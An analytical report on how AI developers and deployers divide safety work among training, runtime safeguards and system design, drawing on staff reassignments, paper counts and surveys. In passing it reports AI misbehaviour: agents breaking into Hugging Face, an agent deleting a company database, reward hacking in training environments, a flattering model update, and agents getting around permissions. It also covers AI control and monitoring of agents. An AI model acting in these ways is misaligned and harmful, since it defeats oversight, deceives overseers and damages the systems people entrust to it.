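OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide better ones. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that safety was embedded across its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the number of "people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI" was materially higher than 119. Google DeepMind also said that people across the company contributed to safety.

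This objection covers two groups. Some people work on safety full time in teams that aren't called safety teams. A company could count them from its own records, so the fact that they are scattered doesn't explain why it gives no number. Others spend only part of their time on safety, and a company would have to estimate their hours. If 500 engineers each spent a fifth of the week on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff. Such an estimate would involve a lot of judgement, but so did Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of its compute.

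The objection itself is plausible. Anthropic expects many of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which cover security, safeguards, alignment and policy, to need large efforts across departments. Some supervision of AI agents also falls to people outside safety teams. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention had become the bottleneck for the agents' output. Employees responded by monitoring their agents and building tools to see what they were doing. Most of this is presumably meant to get good work out of the agents, but someone checking their work for quality may also notice an agent doing something dangerous.

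Headcounts don't measure the work done by AI agents. By August 2026, according to the same study, AI agents directed by employees worked about six hours for every hour an employee worked. In Anthropic's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Two safety teams of ten people could therefore do very different amounts of work, depending on how many agents they run.

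Olson sees a disturbing imbalance between safety and capability staff, and she gives examples of companies getting a lot of public credit for small investments. One person primarily wrote Claude's constitution, the 84-page set of moral guidelines for Anthropic's model. At Google DeepMind, a core team of about a dozen in a workforce of about 4,000 did most of the research on protein folding. But the protein work also earned a Nobel Prize, so it's an odd example if she means that small teams get weak results.

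### What the count shows about layers

We can learn something from the count about the size of the safety effort, but almost nothing about how it is divided, because the count combines work from every layer. Aligning a model with human values is mostly training. Security work combines system design with protecting model weights. A company might protect a user who is losing touch with reality by training the model not to encourage delusions, running a classifier that detects them, or limiting the length of conversations.

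A list of staff by team wouldn't show how effort is divided among training, runtime enforcement and system design either, because one team's work can span these areas. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops training methods and datasets, tests the models, and works on the safety structures around them. According to C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, which retells Anthropic's own description, the company's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and also influences how Anthropic trains its models.

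Glass.ai probably also missed more people in some layers than in others. Alignment researchers are fairly easy to find because they publish papers and describe their research in their profiles. An engineer who restricts an agent's credentials may have the title "infrastructure engineer" and do this as one task among many. Sorting the 373 by job title would therefore overstate training's share, much as counting conference papers does.

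### Anthropic's security push in spring 2026

Reassignments are more informative than staff counts about how safety effort is divided, because a company that announces one usually names the work it wants more people on. They show where managers thought an extra person would be most useful, but not how many people were already doing that work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the first large move, in which the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also temporarily left pretraining (the initial training on a large body of data) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

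Anthropic published this on 31 August, but by its own account the push began in early April, and most teams had met the criteria for returning to their normal work by early summer. Most of the push was therefore over before the July incidents, in which Anthropic's models had reached real systems, came to light, and it wasn't a reaction to them. Some press accounts nonetheless presented it as one. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, for example, reported that the company "is seconding" 150 engineers.

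Anthropic gives three reasons for the push. Its Mythos model had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers, the usual methods of access control and monitoring were no longer enough for its internal agents, and it was adding infrastructure faster than it could secure it. The engineers cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. They also set the computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and tightened the isolation of the environments where workloads run. Most of this is system design, weight security or both, since blocking outbound traffic stops a thief from sending out weights and an agent from reaching the internet. The researchers who moved to safeguards presumably strengthened runtime enforcement as well.

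The 150 people can't all count as safety staff, because reliability and privacy are mostly separate concerns. Even so, the push is decent evidence that Anthropic thought it needed more work on system design. The company had fewer than 5,300 employees in April, so 150 people were at least 2.8 percent of its staff, and it was willing to delay products to free them. But in the push, Anthropic largely overlooked evaluations run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened.

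Training-time safety also got more effort that spring, but without a comparable transfer of staff. In April, Anthropic froze changes for about a month to its production reinforcement-learning environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules it uses in training. The people who had built the environments spent the time testing and fixing them, while other teams rebuilt the review process. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Many of these people did safety work for a month without changing jobs, so a count of reassignments would not include them.

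### Anthropic's second move in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, which runs the finished models. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says that these were also technical employees, but neither account names the teams they were leaving. The second transfer was still under way on 3 December, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

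The reassignment could have added staff to all three layers. Alignment covers training-time safety and some evaluation; safeguards and monitoring belong mostly to runtime enforcement; and security includes system design. It isn't clear from the announcement how the people were divided among the layers, but the projects Amodei described give a rough idea of the work. Anthropic was improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data, which is training-time safety. It had also set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These projects lean towards security, but many security fixes may take fewer people than one difficult alignment project.

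Technical employees made up about 56 percent of Anthropic's staff, according to Financial Express, or roughly 3,000 of the 5,300 people it employed in September. The additional 100 people would be between 3 and 4 percent of those technical employees. The transfer would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff if Glass.ai's March count of 119 was close. Anthropic said that count was much too low, which would make the proportional increase smaller.

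Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He also had a political reason to publicise the changes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation for frontier AI and presents the company's voluntary actions as a demonstration that it believes in the proposals. This motive doesn't make the transfers less real. However, companies rarely announce that they have moved people away from safety, so public reports probably overstate the net gain.

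### OpenAI's reported move

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in September. This figure is much less well supported than Anthropic's. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, discussed the company's response on a Bloomberg podcast that month. Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026) quotes him, in Portuguese translation, as saying that OpenAI slowed several runs and went through a very painful readjustment of many of its processes, but it gives no number or share of engineers.

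If OpenAI did reassign a quarter of its production engineers, as reported, most of them probably went to system design and weight security. The number of people moved is unknown and could be 50 or 500, depending on how many engineers OpenAI counts as production engineers. Some of them may already have spent part of their time on security.

### Where the people came from

Where Anthropic says which teams people moved from, they came from product work, pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. None of the announcements describes moving people from training-time safety to the other layers. Reinforcement learning may be a partial exception, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers who left it had been working on safety or capability. The moves therefore suggest that Anthropic wanted more safety work overall, but are weaker evidence that it thought training had too large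 a share of existing safety effort.

Reassignments also depend on the skills of the available staff. A product engineer can probably learn to tighten permissions or build a monitoring service faster than they can become an alignment researcher. A company short of both security engineers and alignment researchers may move product engineers into security and hire researchers from outside, and only the engineers' move would appear as a reassignment.

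None of these announcements gives full staff counts by team before and after the move, so it's hard to tell whether the safety share of staff rose, especially at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. By Glass.ai's count, Anthropic would have needed roughly 160 to 200 safety staff by September just to keep its March share. It added about 200 employees a month on average between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the teams new hires join could easily affect the safety share more than a single transfer of 100 people.

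## What developers publish and report about their safeguards

Leading developers publish many more papers about training and testing models than about the filters, monitors and permissions around them. This is some of the clearest evidence that safety work leans towards training, but paper counts are an imperfect measure of that work, because a company can use a safeguard it has never described or describe one it hasn't finished building. The amount published about a safeguard is also a poor guide to its cost, since a company may write a long paper about a cheap filter and only a paragraph about an expensive monitor.

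### Counts of papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI released between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. They also used a model to sort each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. For most results, they credited each institution with a fraction of a paper equal to its share of the authors, which reduced the companies' safety total to 255.

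By that measure, safety and reliability made up about 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both categories grew quickly. Papers on risks after deployment remained rare, and very few papers covered the safety of agents.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on eight subjects that they consider risky in deployed products, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up only 4 percent of the companies' output and 6 percent of the universities'. They searched by area of harm rather than by remedy, so the 4 percent isn't the share of research on runtime safeguards. A paper about training a model to hallucinate less would count, because "hallucinations" was a search term, but one about sandboxing a coding agent would count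 only if it happened to use one of the terms. Many of the papers weren't about safety at all. Of those on finance, for example, only 18 percent had passed the safety filter.

Only four papers in the database, about 0.3 percent of the safety papers, dealt with moderation and filtering, which are forms of runtime enforcement. Strauss and colleagues list the search terms for the eight risky subjects but not for this count, so it's hard to tell how many papers on, say, jailbreak detection it left out. Even if the true number were ten times as high, they would make up less than 4 percent of the safety papers.

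Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, made an earlier count with finer categories. They counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, including only technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They assigned each of the resulting 80 papers to the category that fitted best but didn't sort them by layer, so the last column below is only approximate.

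| Category | Papers | Closest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Training |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | None yet |
| Robustness | 10 | Mostly training |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evaluation |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Training or evaluation |
| Honest AI | 3 | Training or monitoring |
| Safety by design | 2 | None |
| Unlearning | 2 | Training |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Evaluation |
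| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Runtime enforcement and system design |

### Sorting the papers into layers

Training-time safety accounts for between 41 and 61 percent of the 80 papers. The lower figure includes only human feedback and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model). The higher figure adds robustness, power-seeking and honesty, although some of that work isn't training. For instance, robustness research includes methods for replacing a chatbot's answer with a stock reply in unfamiliar situations, which is runtime enforcement. Honesty research includes lie detectors, which are a form of monitoring.

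The higher figure is close to the 58 to 64 percent that Ng and colleagues found for training among alignment papers at machine-learning conferences. But the two figures agree only if every mixed category counts as training, so they don't strongly confirm each other.

Another 36 percent of the papers cover interpretability, evaluations and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait so they can study it. None of these areas belongs to a single layer. Delaney and colleagues use "safety by design" to mean alternative ways of building the AI itself, such as with formal proofs about its behaviour, rather than system design.

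Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs among the companies' 80, but this is limited evidence that developers neglect runtime enforcement. Control research assumes that a model may be working against its developer and tries to keep it from doing harm anyway. For example, a weaker but trusted model might check a stronger model's code for hidden backdoors. Delaney and colleagues left out work on reducing risks from systems already in use, so a paper about filtering customers' conversations wouldn't have qualified. The "control" label was also new. They knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research, and it wasn't among the 80.

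They expected the companies to adopt AI control if outside researchers showed it was promising. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, with its second line of defence, and the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026 suggest that the companies have since done so, which makes the zero a poor guide to current practice.

Strauss and colleagues' categories fit the layers less well. Only alignment corresponds to a single layer, training. "Privacy and security" combines attacks on a model's inputs with theft of its weights. The agent category covers dangers from agents however a company might prevent them, and the post-deployment category includes harms such as addictiveness, which a developer could reduce through training. Even the testing category includes some work on problems after deployment. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the testing papers, the models classified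 roughly 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantively with such problems.

The same work can also count as safety in a tally of papers and as capability in a company's compute accounts. Developers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary. Their total counts a paper that improves the technique as safety, whereas Anthropic's compute figures would count a training run as capability if it served both aims equally. Training can therefore make up most of a company's safety papers but relatively little of its safety compute, even if both measurements are accurate.

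### Why runtime work leaves fewer papers

Training methods suit research papers. A researcher can compare a new method with an old one on a public benchmark, and anyone who trains models may want to know the result. Restricting an agent's credentials, by contrast, is work on one company's systems, and an engineer who does it well may have nothing new to publish.

The effect could be large. Suppose a company has 100 people working on training-time safety and another 100 on runtime enforcement and system design. If the first group publishes one paper a year for every two people, and the second publishes one for every twenty, the company will publish 50 papers a year on training and 5 on the other two areas. These rates are invented, but they show how a company that divides its staff equally could publish ten times as many papers on training. Ng and colleagues found a ratio of about 8 to 12.

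Developers often describe their runtime safeguards in documents that the counts leave out. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, while Delaney and colleagues excluded research that companies shared in any form other than a paper.

Companies keep other details secret. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished, because it could help attackers get around the defences it describes. Interpretability research is safer to publish. OpenAI described an example in its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of leading developers. It had given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, early versions of its safeguards and unpublished information about them, including the design of its monitoring system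 and the reasoning of the models that do the monitoring. A count of papers would miss the work OpenAI evidently put into these safeguards.

Developers can also keep training research secret, since better training methods are commercially valuable. Strauss and colleagues report a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which may have been meant to protect its competitive position.

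Company secrecy also can't explain why universities wrote so little about moderation and filtering. The database included 795 academic papers on safety but only four papers on moderation and filtering. University researchers have no product to protect, but they lack customer traffic to study. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies should give outsiders access to such data, and they found little or no published research on how widely or how well firms that build on someone else's model use guardrails. Surveys of those firms can fill part of the gap.

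The counts are also getting old. The count by Strauss and colleagues ends in March 2025, Ng and colleagues searched conference papers from no later than 2025, and no comparable count seems to cover 2026. A new count would need to include company blogs. OpenAI started an Alignment Blog in December 2025, where it has written about training agents to report their own misbehaviour and finding unexpected misalignment in real use. It also described its monitoring of internal coding agents in a post on its website.

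### The safeguards that companies call common

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, has published a report on the mitigations that its members use or study. It calls five types common:

- Capability limitation tries to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model, for example by filtering the training data. This is training-time safety.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when it acts by itself. This is also training-time safety.
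- Detection and intervention covers classifiers and similar tools that examine how people use a model. This is runtime enforcement or monitoring, depending on the tool.
- Access control includes permissions and sandboxes, which are system design, as well as identity checks and staged releases, which mainly limit who can use the model.
- Ecosystem support means helping governments and other organisations defend themselves, for example by sharing information. It falls outside the three layers.

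The list is decent evidence that leading developers don't rely on training alone. It is weaker evidence about how common each measure is, because it includes both measures in use and measures that members are only researching, and it doesn't give the number of members that use each one.

The Forum acknowledges serious limits to training. Filtering out all the dangerous data would also remove knowledge that medical and security researchers need, and a model might still work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove. A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo refusal training.

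The Forum also says that developers currently rely more heavily on mitigations after deployment, because they can implement and assess these more reliably. This is compatible with the claim that developers neglect runtime checks. The remark comes at the end of a passage about unlearning and distillation (here, making specialised models that lack dangerous abilities), so the Forum is comparing runtime checks with these methods, which are still experimental, and not with refusal training, which is standard. A developer could also rely on a classifier to stop most misuse and still spend far more on fine-tuning.

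Members adjust one safeguard to suit another. According to the Forum, a model with stronger behavioural alignment might need fewer restrictions on access. A developer could therefore choose to put little effort into one layer, and an outsider would need to know how well the other layers work before calling that neglect. The Forum says that members test their mitigations both separately and together, so members themselves should have this information.

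### The safeguards that companies say they have

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, emailed its survey to developers in April 2026. Five of the nine companies in the Index answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The four companies that didn't answer the survey also received the four lowest overall scores from the Index's expert reviewers. They may well have weaker safeguards, but reviewers also had less evidence about them, and answering the survey was one of the things the Index assessed. The Institute acknowledges that poor safety work can be difficult to distinguish from poor disclosure.

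Of the survey's 35 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing. Only three are about models companies use internally, and one of these covers the safeguards a company requires when many of its teams have access to a frontier model. OpenAI answered by describing the monitor on its internal coding agents. A reasoning model, set to its maximum effort, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and alerts OpenAI to actions that may go against the user's intentions or break the company's security rules. OpenAI said the monitor covers all standard internal use of coding agents.

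In the survey, OpenAI described this only as monitoring. After the Hugging Face break-in, it described a system for Astra that could also intervene, so it apparently added that ability only afterwards.

Another company ticked four of the survey's listed safeguards. It applies safety measures against misuse while the model runs, keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, and analyses all interactions for abnormal activity. It also monitors outputs live and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious ones, which counts as runtime enforcement. The company did not tick the option for restricting access to "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests.

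The list covered monitoring better than system design, because it had no option for sandboxes or for limits on an agent's credentials. A company with strict isolation could mention it only under "other", so these answers can't show that developers put less work into isolation than into monitoring.

Developers' answers about outside testing provide some indirect evidence of their safeguards. Google DeepMind said it had given testers a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro without the runtime mitigations relevant to their field. OpenAI gave testers models without filters or training to refuse harmful requests. So both companies must have runtime safeguards that are separate from the model and can be switched off. OpenAI also said that outside safety tests were completed only after it had made the model broadly available to its own staff. For at least part of the time its staff were using the model, OpenAI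 therefore had to rely on internal safeguards to catch any problems the tests hadn't yet found.

System design comes up in a question about emergencies. OpenAI said it can restore an earlier version of a model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, after an update had made the model excessively flattering. Z.ai ticked every emergency measure listed, including a live drill and a successful test of restoring an earlier model within the past year.

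Yet Z.ai also said that it had no published safety framework and had not commissioned independent tests before releasing its model. If its answers about emergencies are accurate, someone who judged the company by its lack of a published framework would underestimate what it has in place. But the Institute can't check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so the survey wouldn't reveal inaccurate answers.

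A published safety framework can also make a company look better protected than it is, because some of the safeguards it describes may not be fully in operation. OpenAI said that it was still implementing its framework. Anthropic and Meta said that most of the measures in theirs were fully in operation, and Google DeepMind said that all of its measures were.

The Index's grades don't help much in comparing layers. One of its 37 indicators covers internal monitoring and control, but reviewers graded it together with strategy, safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in this group, a D+. Reviewers criticised the industry's focus on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The same criticism applies to a monitor that only sends alerts.

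### Safeguards without a price

The survey has no question about how much a company spends on safety or how much compute it uses. The closest question is about the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team. Z.ai gave the only number, "10+", for a team that works on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and other product protections. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI named teams or projects but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also declined to give Olson theirs.

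OpenAI's list of eight teams and projects doesn't obviously lean towards training. Two entries are explicitly about evaluation, two are about interpretability, and one is about oversight and control. But the list doesn't include staff numbers, so a project with five people looks as large as one with fifty. OpenAI was asked about research teams, so the engineers who maintain classifiers or permissions may not appear in the answer.

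OpenAI did mention some sums, but they were for work outside the company. It offered $2 million in grants for independent research on AI and mental health. The OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm, committed at least $1 billion over a year to a programme that includes AI resilience. The Index separately records $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, which funds independent research. These figures don't show what OpenAI spends on its own monitors or sandboxes.

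The Institute couldn't get such figures from public documents either. For example, it says it can't assess what companies invest in cybersecurity to protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Future surveys could ask how much compute a monitor adds, how much of the company's work it covers, and how many engineers maintain permissions and sandboxes. OpenAI has already published the first of these figures, its 20 percent overhead, so at least some companies could provide them.

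## Surveys of organisations that deploy AI

Many organisations that deploy AI seem to do no safety training. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents serve real users and found that 14 used existing models without changing the weights. These teams inherit the developer's safety training, so their own safety effort can only go into runtime enforcement, system design and evaluation.

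### The teams behind the figures

Pan and colleagues work mostly at American universities, with co-authors at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025 they spoke to engineers on each of the 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes. Fourteen of the systems were in full production and six in late pilots. The agents process insurance claims, diagnose outages, migrate old code and answer technical questions, among other things.

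The researchers also ran a 47-question online survey. They advertised it at a Berkeley summit on agents, at an industry meetup, in an online course and on social media. The main results come from the 86 valid responses, out of 306, that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions or stop before the section on evaluation, so some percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

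| Finding | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Team uses existing models without changing weights | 70% | 20 (interviews) |
| Agent runs at most ten steps before it needs user input | 68% | 60 |
| Agent runs at most four steps before it needs user input | 47% | 60 |
| People write the system prompt, alone or with a model's help | 79% | 53 |
| People check the quality of outputs | 74% | 31 |
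| Another model judges outputs | 52% | 31 |

The 70 percent figure matters most here, but it comes from the smallest group, of 20 teams. Even if those teams were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. Pan and colleagues instead found them through professional networks and events, and looked for agents that had reached real users, so the sample leaves out most failed projects and probably many deployers with little expertise. The researchers recommend reading their results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

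Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, supported the research with gifts. Several of them sell AI products and would benefit from the impression that agents work well in practice, but they have no obvious interest in how many steps an agent takes before it stops.

### Weights and prompts

Six of the 20 teams used models with altered weights. Five fine-tuned on examples, two routinely and three only for certain clients. The sixth used a model trained with reinforcement learning for scientific work. Pan and colleagues report knowledge of a particular business, cost and speed as the reasons, but not safety. Safety effort during training could therefore be close to zero even among deployers that train models.

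The other teams avoided fine-tuning because it takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Upgrades cause trouble even without fine-tuning, and one team kept old models running beside new ones because its prompts and tests depended on how the old ones behaved. A deployer that did its own safety training would have to repeat that training and retest the result for every new model, whereas a permission that stops an agent from writing to a database still works after an upgrade.

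Deployers put much effort into prompts. About half of the prompts in the survey were shorter than 500 tokens, but four of 33 exceeded 10,000. The interviews suggest that long prompts grow over time as teams add guardrails, policies and instructions for exceptional cases. This fits the criticism that deployers rely heavily on prompts. Writing prompts falls outside training, runtime enforcement and system design, but if a survey counted it as safety work, it could easily turn out to take more hours than anything else.

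### Short runs as a safeguard

A limit on the number of steps is system design because it holds regardless of how the developer trained the model. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious error, an agent has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one in ten steps and a 63 percent chance in 100 steps. Splitting a 100-step job into ten runs gives a person the chance to catch an error before the agent builds on it in later runs, though it doesn't make errors rarer over the whole job.

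Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also used a fixed workflow to limit which steps their agent could take. The insurance agent, for instance, looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It carries out each step by itself but can't choose a different goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox and with strict automated tests on the agent's changes.

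Teams mostly adopted these limits to make their agents reliable. They told Pan and colleagues that they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that the constrained design already provided security. A manager who had to report the team's safety budget might well leave these limits out. The limits also prevent the agent from doing some useful work, and that loss would be hard to include even if the manager tried.

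The 68 percent figure probably overstates the protection. The survey measured how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from the user, which could be approval for a risky action or just the next request. A tool that completes a line of code, for example, stops after a step or two because it has finished. Pan and colleagues did find that prototypes and research systems run longer than deployed ones. This suggests that some teams tighten the limits before release, but it could also mean that agents with loose limits seldom get released.

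Limiting agents to short runs also does little to prevent a single disastrous step. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in one call, and an approval step would have helped only if the approver had paid attention.

Limits on access are more useful against such a step, and several of the interviewed teams had them:

- Six teams made their agents read-only. One such agent diagnoses outages and proposes a fix, which a human engineer then carries out.
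- Three teams ran agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. A code migration agent tests its changes in a copy of the real system, and the changes go live only after software has verified them.
- One team built a layer of simplified functions around its production tools and let the agent use only those.
- One team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it. The team said this remained difficult, because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

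One team seems to appear twice in this list, so at most ten of the 20 described a limit of this kind. More may have had one, since the interviews were open-ended and security was only one of many topics. Six teams used models with altered weights, and none gave safety as the reason. These counts are decent evidence that deployers favour system design over training, but they don't measure the hours spent on each.

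Whether half the teams is enough depends on what the agents can access. In the survey, 69 percent of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data, but 52 percent mainly served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams often started with employees because mistakes did less harm there and someone could step in.

### How teams check results

Pan and colleagues asked respondents which evaluation methods gave them confidence that their system consistently produced high-quality outputs, however they defined "high quality". People did some of the checking in 74 percent of cases, a second model acted as judge in 52 percent, and fixed rules were used in 42 percent. The human category combined expert review with checking citations, collecting feedback from a crowd and red-teaming, so the 74 percent figure doesn't measure how many deployers test for dangerous behaviour.

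Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Building a benchmark can take months in a field like insurance, where public data is scarce and experts have to label the examples.

Some of this checking belongs to other layers because it happens while the agent is in use. Requiring an engineer to carry out the agent's recommendation is an approval step, so it counts as system design. Two teams had a model score its confidence in each response and sent the low-scoring ones to an expert. This is runtime enforcement if the response waits for the expert's decision. They also had experts review a random sample of the confident responses, which is probably only monitoring. The survey didn't separate judges used during development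 from judges that can hold back a live response, so the share of deployers with a working runtime check is unknown.

Pan and colleagues also asked which of five categories were most important for development and deployment, though they present the ranking as a list of challenges. Of the 29 people who answered, only one (3 percent) ranked "transparency and governance" first, against 38 percent for "core technical performance". This result could easily mislead readers about how much deployers care about safety, because so few people answered and the questionnaire had no category for safety. Security was grouped with software testing and connecting to older systems.

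### What executives report

Business surveys are much larger, but their questions are less directly about engineering. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, which the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Two of the lead authors run McKinsey's AI consulting arm, so the firm has a financial interest in how companies spend on AI.

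Forty percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The number of organisations with agents to restrain is therefore growing mainly among large companies.

Twenty-eight percent of the survey's respondents said their organisation spent more than 10 percent of its information and communication technology budget on AI, but the report doesn't separate spending on safeguards from other AI spending. The report also covers the risks that organisations are "working to mitigate", including unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. The 6 percent of respondents who reported the largest financial gains from AI were much more likely than others to be working on that risk. However, an organisation that has written a policy could give the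 same answer as one that has put every agent in a sandbox.

The wording on human oversight has a similar weakness. Respondents could say that their organisation had determined how and when a model's outputs need a human in the loop, but an organisation could have decided this without yet building the approval step. Many respondents may not know whether the step exists, because more than 70 percent of those who use AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers.

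McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on a smaller and better-informed group. Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. It scored each organisation's "responsible AI" practices from 1 to 4 in five areas, one of which was the governance and control of agents. The average overall score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year.

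At level 3, an organisation has all the necessary practices in place. Only about 30 percent reached that level for agents, which suggests that about 70 percent lacked at least one necessary practice. This is the best evidence from the business surveys discussed here that deployers' safeguards are incomplete. It is less clear which safeguards they lack, because the score combines technical controls with governance. Organisations scored about as low on strategy, so their controls on agents weren't unusually far behind. Some may also have scored low because they had few agents to control.

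In *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI had higher scores and were much more likely to earn substantial profits from AI. It concludes that such investment helps to create value, but company size could explain much of the association, since a large and profitable company can more easily spend $25 million. McKinsey doesn't give a total to compare the $25 million with, so readers can't calculate the share spent on safety. Its definition of responsible AI covers fairness, explainability, privacy and data governance as well as security, so a bank could spend the full amount and still do very little to restrict its agents.

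Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) appears to use the same survey, so the two publications shouldn't count as independent evidence. It describes a survey that the AI Index ran with McKinsey, and it gives the same average score of 2.3 and the same 8 percent of organisations reporting AI incidents. It adds that the share of businesses without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent, that 48 percent named budget constraints as an obstacle, and that the survey had no respondents from China.

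McKinsey says the frequency of incidents was stable because the share of organisations reporting any stayed at 8 percent, while Stanford HAI says incidents increased because half of those organisations had three to five, up from 30 percent. Both can be true, but 8 percent of 500 organisations is only 40, so half is about 20, and a few organisations could account for much of the change.

### Gaps that come from the question

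A survey can appear to show a large gap between the use of AI and the safeguards around it, even if none exists, by comparing planned use with current safeguards. Deloitte (2026), a firm that advises companies on AI, reports that 74 percent of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, while 21 percent now have a mature model for governing them. It presents this as agents scaling faster than their guardrails.

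A survey can show a large gap between the share of companies using or planning to use agents and the share with mature governance, even when every agent in use is well governed. For example, 20 of 100 companies might use agents today, with 54 more planning to within two years. If all 20 current users and one company that is still preparing have mature governance, the survey would show 74 percent with agents in use or planned and 21 percent with mature governance, a gap of 53 points. The percentages would be the same if none of the 20 current users had mature governance and 21 other companies did. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to ask companies that use agents now which controls they have.

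The second question also has a stricter standard, since any plan to deploy agents counts towards the 74 percent but only a "mature" governance model counts towards the 21 percent. A company with tight permissions but an incomplete governance document might answer no.

Sampling can also produce a misleading figure. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* cites a survey by the professional association IAPP and Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance. More than 670 professionals took part, and about 77 percent of their organisations were working on AI governance. If most respondents worked in governance or a related field, the share among all organisations would be lower, because organisations that employ such people are more likely to do this work. About half of the governance professionals worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. Much of the money for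 AI governance may therefore pay for policies and legal review, which fall outside the three layers.

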